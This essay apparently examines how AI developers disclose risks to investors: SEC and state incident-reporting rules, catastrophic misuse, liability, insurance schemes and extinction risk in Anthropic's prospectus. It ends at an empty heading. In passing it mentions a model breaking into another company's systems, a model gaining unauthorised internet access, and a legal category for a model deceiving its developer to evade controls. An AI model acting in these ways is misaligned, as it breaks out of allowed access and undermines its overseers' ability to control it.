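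In the best-known case from a listed developer, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023 after its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. The mistake itself did almost no damage. Investors mainly feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of how much a model failure costs.

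Future studies will face two further difficulties. Researchers often compare a company with its closest competitors, but this will underestimate the effect of an incident that lowers share prices across the industry. Investors may also learn from an incident that a model is more capable than they had thought, which could offset some of the fall in the company's share price. For example, a company whose unreleased model broke into another company's systems has a safety problem but may also have a very strong product.

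### Who has to hear about an incident

A developer may have to report an incident to investors, to a state government, to both or to neither. The three main US rules have different triggers as well as different deadlines:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | The public |
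| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that it occurred | The state |

Suppose a listed developer discovers a serious incident on Monday 4 January 2027 and recognises it as one the same day. It must report to New York by Thursday and to California by 19 January. If it also decides on Monday that the incident is a material cybersecurity incident, it must file Form 8-K by Friday. But it may need time to judge materiality, and the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" without setting a fixed number of days. If the developer decides on 25 January, it has until 29 January to tell investors, by which time both states would have known about the incident for at least ten days.

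The cybersecurity item of Form 8-K covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. The break-in at Hugging Face also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a listed company in OpenAI's position would have had to consider whether the incident was material. If a model damages only someone else's systems, as in the case Meta disclosed, the developer may not have to report the incident under this item. Some reformers therefore propose a separate item for AI.

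California's definition is narrow in a different way, because all but one of its categories require harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with such laws, notes that the company's safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An event could therefore be serious under the company's policy without being reportable under the law.

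If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model and had not yet hurt anyone with them, Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell its shareholders, but SB 53 would not require it to report the theft to California.

A developer whose model deceives it during internal work would have to tell California if the risk was serious enough. It might not tell shareholders, because it had found no damage to its systems or had judged the event immaterial. California exempts these reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more fully, and it keeps useful details from attackers. But an investor could read that a model had deceived its developer without learning which developer it was. A private company such as OpenAI may tell only the regulator about an incident, even one that meets the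 8-K definition.

Developers do not have to report some other incidents. None of the three rules clearly required OpenAI to report the internet access of 20 September, because the company was private, no injury is known, and the New York act was not yet in force. OpenAI published an account anyway. Investors who compare developers by their number of known incidents could therefore mistake a company that publishes less for a safer one.

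## Catastrophic misuse and losses larger than the company

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm. The person responsible could be a criminal, a terrorist or a government official, and there may be no bug for engineers to fix afterwards. As a rough guide to scale, California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

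The largest developers could pay for a disaster at the low end of that range. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its public offering. But a cyberattack on several power grids or an engineered disease could cause more damage than any company is worth, and far more than the CrowdStrike outage did.

### Cyberattack and biology in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic lists "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" among the possible misuses of its models, Nolan reports. It tells investors that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and avoid detection, and that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm". It describes a catastrophe only as a possibility. It also warns that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards may not stop them, according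 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

An investor learns from this what kinds of misuse to worry about, but not how often people attempt them or how often the safeguards fail. Anthropic gave a little more detail in a September report. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the report described misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, and attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic said it had blocked such efforts. But a developer can count only the attempts it notices, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a report.

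SpaceX covered all its risks, including those of rockets and satellites, in 38 pages, compared with Anthropic's 93, according to Ortutay.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

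Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. They combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The NCSC said organisations in several sectors were reporting such incidents.

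The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Its evidence is therefore about the number and cost of attacks, and doesn't establish that criminals can now cause a catastrophe. Cost still matters because ransomware gangs used to need a paid team, which limited how many victims were worth attacking, according to a cyber risk analyst quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a human chose the target and an AI agent did everything else.

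A shareholder's risk also depends on whose model the attacker used. The developer of an open model cannot switch off copies that other people are running. A developer that sells access can close an account, but an illegal reseller may open another. If investigators trace an attack to that developer's model, news reports will name the developer.

### How the loss reaches shareholders

Victims can sue the developer for damages, which is the most obvious way misuse could lead to losses. Even a developer that wins may spend years and a great deal of money on its defence.

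A government could also order the company to withdraw the model before a court decided who was to blame. The US government has already restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through export controls that were not prompted by a catastrophe. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day. If the withdrawn model brought in half of that, a share assumed here for illustration, a 30-day withdrawal would cost about $2.8 billion in sales. A permanent ban would cost far more, and the company would still have to pay for the computing power it had ordered.

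Customers may leave even without any order. A bank, for example, might stop buying from a developer whose model attackers used to empty another bank's accounts, to avoid having to justify the purchase to its regulator. If the developer responds by tightening its safeguards, the model will probably refuse more legitimate requests, and the customers who made them may leave too.

A disaster that involved only a competitor's model could also lead to new rules for every developer. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although none of them had failed. The owners sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. An AI developer might receive no compensation, particularly if the new rule applied only to future models.

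### Who bears the harm

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about the same as Anthropic at its offering price, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses its model to do $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. Their expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion a year. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear the rest, which is at least $35 billion a year.

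The 1% and the $5 trillion are invented, but the gap appears whenever the damage exceeds the value of the company. It affects how much a company will spend on safety. A new safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm a year but save shareholders at most $7.5 billion. A board that cared only about the share price would refuse to pay $10 billion a year for it, even though society would gain more than twice the cost.

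Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a defendant who lacks the money to pay a court judgment is partly shielded from it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and have too little reason to buy liability insurance. His argument applies most clearly to small firms, but a company worth $1.5 trillion also could not pay in full for a $5 trillion loss.

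Victims would not receive $1.5 trillion either, because most of a frontier developer's market value reflects profits investors expect in future, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. Victims could claim the company's cash and the proceeds from selling its models and processors, but they would have to share this money with suppliers and lenders. Shareholders could therefore lose their entire investment while victims recovered only a few percent of their losses.

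The incentive to take care may be stronger than this suggests. Executives could lose their reputations and jobs, and sometimes go to prison, and many of them know people who would be among the victims. The company also has a good reason to install safeguards against a $5 trillion attack if they would also prevent $20 billion attacks, which it would have to pay for in full. This incentive is weaker for safeguards that are useful only against the very worst attacks.

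Some lawyers would change limited liability itself. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm to outsiders that a company cannot cover. In the example, a person with $1,500 of shares owns a billionth of the company, and would owe up to $3,500 more even if the company managed to pay victims $1.5 trillion. Defenders of limited liability reply that few people would buy shares on those terms, and that those who did would tend to have nothing for a court to seize.

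Securities disclosure covers losses to investors. The $35 billion that falls on other people is material to a shareholder only if it also leads to losses for the company, for example through new rules or lost sales. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

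### What a small yearly chance of ruin does to the share price

A 1% chance of ruin each year should reduce a company's share price by much more than 1%, because the risk recurs and ruin would end all later profits. At that rate, the chance of ruin within 50 years is about 39%.

A standard formula for the value of a company whose cash flow grows steadily can include this risk:

value = cash flow ÷ (r + h − g)

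Here the cash flow is next year's, r is the yearly return that investors require, h is the yearly chance of ruin and g is the yearly growth of the cash flow. Investors discount a payment by r for each year they wait for it. The chance that the company fails before paying reduces the payment's expected value by roughly another h per year, so h is added to r. Growth makes later payments larger, so g is subtracted.

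With r at 10%, g at 5% and a cash flow of $75 billion, the results are:

| Yearly chance of ruin (h) | r + h − g | Value of the company | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $1.5 trillion | – |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | $1.47 trillion | 2% |
| 1% | 6% | $1.25 trillion | 17% |
| 3% | 8% | $0.94 trillion | 38% |

A 1% annual risk lowers the company's value by $250 billion, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about limited liability. With the risk priced in, shareholders have $1.25 trillion to lose, so their expected loss in the first year is $12.5 billion. If that expected loss grows by 5% a year, the yearly losses have a total present value of $250 billion at a 10% discount rate.

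The drop depends heavily on the other two numbers. If g were 2% instead of 5%, a 1% chance of ruin would reduce the value by 11%, because less of the value would lie in the distant future. The formula also assumes constant growth, which poorly describes a company like Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter. An investor who has already raised r because AI seems dangerous would count that danger twice by also adding h.

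The formula does not include the size of the disaster. Once the damage is large enough to ruin the company, an attack costing $2 trillion and one costing $5 trillion have the same effect on the share price. As shareholders, investors therefore have a financial reason to care about the probability of ruin, but not about how much harm occurs beyond that point. Whether they should treat human extinction differently is a separate question.

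### Whether a developer is liable for a user's crime

Shareholders could lose much less than these sums suggest if the law does not hold developers responsible. No American court seems to have decided whether a frontier developer must pay for a disaster that a user caused on purpose. Families who sue over a user's suicide raise a different question, because the user is the victim.

To win a negligence claim, victims would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their losses. Under the traditional rule, a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

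*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is somewhat reassuring for developers. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had aided the group by hosting and recommending its content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the companies had offered the same service to everyone and had given the attackers no special help. A developer could make the same argument about a general-purpose model. But the relatives had sued under an anti-terrorism law that requires knowing assistance, which a negligence claim does not require.

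The litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001 is more encouraging for victims. Families sued the airlines for letting the hijackers board and Boeing for making cockpit doors too easy to break open. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims, because the defendants could have foreseen that hijackers might crash a plane. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable after warning its shareholders about it. The warning would not prove carelessness, though, since a company can foresee a danger and take every reasonable step against it.

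Proving causation may be a greater obstacle for victims. An attacker may have used several models along with textbooks and search engines. If a free model would have been just as useful, the developer can argue that its own model made no difference. Victims would also need records of what the attacker asked, which may be on the attacker's computer.

Liability also depends on the type of harm. The economic loss rule would not stop people injured in a biological attack from suing. But if a cyberattack closed thousands of businesses for a week, the harm would be mostly financial, and the rule could defeat many of the owners' claims even if the developer had been careless.

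Congress might change the law after a large enough disaster. Eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, a new act limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and created a public fund, which paid victims and their families about $7 billion. Shareholders in a frontier developer might hope for similar protection, but an AI company would probably get less public sympathy than the airlines did.

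### AI exclusions and self-insurance

*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. Anthropic adds that any single insurer, and possibly even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one.

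Insurers have also been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim merely because someone accused it of using AI.

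Permission to exclude a risk isn't the same as excluding it. AIG obtained permission and said that it had no current plans to use it. Even so, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, looked at 14 kinds of AI risk across eight types of business insurance and found most combinations excluded:

| Cover | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Available | 13 |
| Limited | 9 |
| Excluded | 90 |

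These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, but they may also affect developers. A hospital that cannot insure its use of a model may decide not to buy it, or may ask the developer to accept more of the risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already agreed to some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.

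Insurers lack a record of past AI disasters to set prices from, and they fear that thousands of claims will arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, worth $10 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and one attack on it harms them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million, but an insurer with $100 million in reserves, enough to cover independent losses, would now have a 1% chance of going bankrupt that year.

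AI developers have little insurance of their own. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, although Semafor notes that sources disagreed about the figure. That amount would cover 0.006% of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster. Specialist AI insurers usually limit cover to $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers may also dispute a claim if a foreign government was behind the attack, since many policies exclude acts of war. The drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over about $1.4 billion of losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the US government attributed to Russia's military. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024.

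OpenAI and Anthropic have explored self-insurance through a captive, a subsidiary funded to insure its parent's own risks. A captive makes the company save for claims in advance and can buy some cover from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Apart from that cover, claims are still paid with shareholders' money. A captive can spread the cost of a $500 million claim over time, but it offers little protection against a loss larger than the company.

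AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money helps pay for the damage. The bonds would draw on a much larger pool of capital than insurance does, and their prices would give the public a running estimate of the risk. But buyers, like insurers, would need a way to estimate that risk. The existing market, which mainly covers storms and earthquakes, was worth somewhat over $50 billion in 2025, about 1% of the loss in the example.

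### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors without insurance against a serious accident, which private insurers would cover only in part. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was $60 million at the time. The government would cover up to $500 million more, and the act capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

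Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. An operator must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

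Each operator pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial plant, the industry set up an institute to inspect its own reactors. Insurers paid only about $71 million for the accident, so the shared fund remains untested.

In July 2026, 37 people from insurers, research bodies and two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched an AI version of this arrangement. According to CSIS, they suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond both. A $30 billion fund would cover 0.6% of a $5 trillion loss. Nearly all the rest would fall on taxpayers or go unpaid, so the developers would still bear only a small part of the harm.

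CSIS supports preparing such a scheme but warns against copying the nuclear one too closely. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator. Companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, and one failure could cause losses in thousands of them. In cases of misuse, investigators would also have to establish which model the attacker used before they could tell which developer's insurance should pay, a problem that rarely arises with reactors.

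### Should cover be compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Insurers would inspect developers before covering them and charge careless ones more. Victims could still be compensated if the company failed. Shareholders would also get an outside opinion on the risk, since a doubled premium would probably mean the insurer had found something worrying.

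Compulsory insurance would change small developers' incentives the most. A company worth $5 billion could not pay for a $50 billion disaster, and the premium would make it take that risk seriously. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay $50 billion itself, so a policy of that size would barely change its incentives and might even weaken them by moving the loss to someone else. In the $5 trillion example, the policy would have to cover the $3.5 trillion that the company could not pay, but all the world's reinsurers together had about $750 billion of capital in 2025. A law requiring more cover than anyone would sell would amount to a ban on frontier AI.

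Insurers may also be poor inspectors. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the history of cyber insurance and concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of coverage while requiring few security measures from customers. They also concluded that insurers had arguably helped fund ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS thinks licensed independent auditors could fix this by giving insurers reliable information about how companies use AI. The idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report.

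Others doubt that the government needs to step in. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about everyday losses such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, but cyber insurers have never paid for a loss close to $5 trillion.

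Even people who sell AI insurance see limits to what it can do about catastrophic misuse. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue* (2025) reports that Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks governments should play a key role in regulating the largest risks, such as AI's ability to help create biological weapons. His company insures each customer for at most $50 million.

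## Whether human extinction is a risk to investors

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that the company acknowledges this concern even "within our organization". An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. According to Mills, no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes in its risk factors. Risk factors are meant to help people decide whether to buy a share, so it isn't obvious that extinction belongs among them.

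### The case for including it

Some senior people at Anthropic consider extinction more than a remote possibility. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan reports. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the company in September 2026 and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. The State of AI reports that Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

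Researchers elsewhere have given similar numbers. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The paper adds that most economists are less worried.

Under *Basic*, a company must weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and investors would lose everything. In the valuation formula for catastrophic misuse, a 1% yearly chance of ruin reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $250 billion. An investor who accepted Hubinger's estimate would therefore consider this risk one of the most important facts about Anthropic.

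### Three disasters and two investors

Suppose that two people each have $100,000 in shares. One has put all of it into a single AI developer. The other is a diversified investor, who holds a small part of most large companies and has 2% of the money in that developer. The developer's model could cause any of these disasters:

| Disaster | What happens | Loss to the single-company investor | Loss to the diversified investor |
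|---|---|---|---|
| Company failure | The developer's shares become worthless and other companies are unharmed | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Depression | The developer's shares become worthless, the economy halves and all other shares lose half their value | $100,000 | $51,000 |
| Extinction | Everyone dies | Everything | Everything |

The single-company investor loses the same amount in a company failure as in a depression, but the diversified investor loses about 25 times as much in a depression as in a company failure. That may be an underestimate, because US shares lost more than 80% of their value between 1929 and 1932, when output fell by about a quarter.

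The two investors should therefore disagree about safety spending. A safeguard might cost the developer 3% of its value and remove a 1% chance of a depression. The single-company investor would pay $3,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, and should vote against it. The diversified investor would pay $60 to avoid an expected loss of $510, and should vote for it. If the safeguard prevented only a company failure, the diversified investor would avoid an expected loss of $20 and should vote against it too.

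A diversified investor also owns shares in the developer's competitors, so if a safeguard drives some customers to those competitors, the investor recovers part of the loss. But the investor also owns many companies that hope to profit from AI. If the safeguard delayed useful models enough to lower all share prices by 1%, it would cost the investor $1,000, and voting for it would no longer make financial sense.

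Both investors have the same interest in avoiding extinction, and money is the smallest part of it. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth more than $100,000. The method is designed for much smaller risks, but even a tenth of that sum would justify paying $3,000 for the safeguard. The investors would have this reason to pay even if they owned no shares.

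### Whether extinction helps an investor choose between shares

If extinction destroys every asset, it may give investors no reason to prefer one share to another. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) prove a version of this. An asset's price depends on what it will pay in each possible future and how much investors would value the money there. Money is worth nothing to investors after extinction, so those futures add nothing to the price of any asset. The chance of extinction cancels out in the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date.

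Suppose two shares are worth $100 and $50 when nobody expects extinction. If investors then see a 10% chance of extinction before either share pays anything, the prices fall to $90 and $45. The first share is still worth twice as much as the second. A company failure or a depression would not have this effect, because safe bonds would keep paying, and other shares would keep all their value after a company failure or half of it in a depression.

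However, the result applies only to payments on the same date, and companies earn their profits at different times. Extinction risk, like any other yearly chance of ruin, therefore lowers the value of a fast-growing company more than that of a slow-growing one. In the valuation formula, a 1% yearly chance lowers the value of a company growing at 5% a year by 17%, but that of a company with no growth by only 9%.

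The two prices also keep the same ratio only if extinction is equally likely whether the companies do well or badly. AI developers probably do best in the futures where AI becomes very powerful, and those may also be the most dangerous. The invented payments below compare a developer with a supermarket chain, assuming that AI has an even chance of becoming very powerful:

| | AI developer | Supermarket chain |
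|---|---|---|
| Payment if AI becomes very powerful and people survive | $300 | $100 |
| Payment if AI does not become very powerful | $100 | $100 |
| Average payment with no extinction risk | $200 | $100 |
| Average payment if very powerful AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone | $170 | $90 |

The developer's average falls by 15% and the supermarket's by 10%. An investor who learned of the danger would then have a reason to prefer the supermarket, even though extinction would make both shares worthless.

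*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI taking their jobs, because the shares would rise in value when the investors' other income fell. A 1% chance of a sudden leap in AI makes the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares. Extinction risk reduces this premium, because the insurance is useless if everyone dies. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says that one of its other propositions is wrong as stated.

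Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that apply to everyone, which is a reason for the supermarket not to warn its investors about extinction, even though its shares also lost value in the example. The supermarket can also do nothing about this risk. Anthropic's warning is more than a general one because Anthropic makes a product that might cause the disaster, and its decisions might make the disaster more or less likely.

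### Compensation and probability

A warning about extinction is useful to investors mainly before they buy shares, when they can offer less or decide not to buy. The fact that no one could sue over a misleading prospectus after extinction is therefore a weak reason to leave the warning out. Companies routinely disclose the risk of bankruptcy, even though shareholders usually recover very little from a bankrupt company. Shareholders could also sue long before any disaster. If leaked documents showed that a developer had hidden a high internal estimate of extinction risk, its share price might fall sharply, and shareholders could sue over that loss.

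The risk of extinction affects how much people should save, even if money lost in an extinction is no loss to its owner, who could never have spent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a selfish person with one who cares about descendants. The selfish person discounts the future by their own yearly chance of dying plus the yearly chance of extinction. The other person discounts it only by the chance of extinction if their family's size stays constant, because births then make up for individual deaths.

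Suppose the yearly chance of extinction rises from 0.1% to 1%, and each person also has a 2% yearly chance of dying from other causes. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 2.1% to 3%, but the family's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The family's chance of surviving to enjoy its savings in 50 years falls from 95% to about 61%. Someone investing for grandchildren therefore has more reason to care about the warning than someone investing for their own retirement.

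Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. Their argument is strongest if the danger stays high every year, because humanity might avoid extinction one year and still die out the next. If most of the danger falls within a few years, surviving them would be worth far more.

The lack of reliable probabilities is a more serious problem. Insurers and lenders have long records of company failures, and there is at least some history of depressions. In 2006, the economist Robert Barro used 20th-century wars and slumps to estimate a 1.7% yearly chance that a country's output per person would fall by 15% or more. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction this way. Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because anyone looking at the record must belong to a species that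 survived. Growiec and Prettner point out that people easily dismiss risks without precedent as speculative, however large they are.

The estimates from Anthropic's staff are therefore judgments rather than measurements. Fortune (2026) treated Coxon's warning as serious but called for more information and evidence to support it. If the yearly chance of extinction were 0.01% rather than 1%, the $1.5 trillion company would lose only 0.2% of its value, or about $3 billion. Reasonable people can disagree about that chance by a factor of 100, which is enough to change whether the risk is material.

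That uncertainty is a reason for a company to explain its judgment rather than omit the subject. *Basic* does not require a precise probability, and investors can learn something from the opinion of a chief executive who has seen unpublished test results. It is a separate legal question whether public statements by staff can make a prospectus misleading if the prospectus is vaguer than those statements.

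### What interest rates and share prices show

Economists have looked for signs that investors expect AI to transform or end the world. Share prices are hard to interpret because successful AI could raise future profits, while fear of extinction makes those profits worth less to investors. Chow and colleagues therefore study real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or if they expect to die, so in both cases borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

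A standard formula for this is:

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set it at 1 for a rough calculation. With impatience at 1% and growth at 1%, the real rate is 2%. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to impatience, raising the rate only from 2% to about 3%. Many other things can move interest rates by a point, so rates might not look unusual even if investors fully believed Hubinger.

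Some evidence suggests that individuals behave as the theory predicts. Chow and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. It is less certain whether people would react the same way to a danger everyone shares.

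Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If new models had made investors more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth, yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

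In the economists' simplest model, an average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If the second effect lasted and added up, 30 releases would have lowered that chance by 2.9 points. Investors would then have had to put the chance at 2.9% a year or more before the first release, which seems implausibly high. Inflation-linked and ordinary bonds also moved by different amounts, which a change in extinction risk alone could not explain.

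"Extreme outcome" covers both extinction and a future of unlimited plenty. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi show that the two have identical effects on asset prices. Money would be useless in both, because after extinction nobody would be left to spend it, and with unlimited plenty people could already have everything. A study of prices in their model therefore could not determine which of the two investors expected.

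Other economists question whether yields are a good signal. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and safe interest rates still fall to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi discuss related explanations, for example that AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or make US government debt safer. They also note that Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on their work, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors might think open models are more dangerous or will do more for growth.

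Anthropic's own share sale is no easier to interpret. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) observes that investors bought $81 billion of shares despite the warning, and that money can't protect anyone from the danger. But Anthropic had talked about extinction for years, so the warning was hardly new. Even an investor who put the risk at 10% might buy the shares because of the 90% chance that extinction doesn't happen.

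### How Anthropic words the warning

Mowshowitz objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

A natural objection to discussing human extinction in a prospectus is that the document exists to describe risks to the business. Ortutay describes risk factors as things that could hurt shareholders' investments. Anthropic follows this approach when it warns that its models might develop faster than its safety measures. It lists safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation as possible results, and concludes that these "could adversely affect our business". A long discussion of humanity's future would tell a buyer little more about the shares.

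Disclosures of these risks can sound absurd. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) mocks a passage about flaws that could spread from one Claude model to the next and become difficult to detect. Anthropic ends the passage by warning that its ability to deploy its most advanced models "could be adversely affected".

The purpose of a prospectus explains why Anthropic describes harm to its business, but doesn't justify vague wording. The SEC's plain English rule requires companies to use the active voice and concrete words in their risk factors. "Our models could kill people" describes a business risk just as "harm could occur" does, and it also states whose product would cause the harm.

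Anthropic also has a reason to discuss extinction that most companies lack. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The board could therefore delay a profitable model to reduce the risk of extinction, and shareholders would bear the cost even if the danger turned out not to be real. A diversified investor might welcome that decision, though someone with all their savings in Anthropic might object to it.

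## Regulation and government intervention

Anthropic's board can delay a profitable model it considers dangerous, and a government can force the same delay even if the board disagrees. In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. Governments can also fine developers for breaking published rules and, in the extreme case, could ban the product or take over the company. Investors can quickly look up the largest possible fine, but they could not have learned from any published rule what would trigger the June order, which almost certainly cost Anthropic far more than any fine under state AI law.

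### Fines under published AI laws

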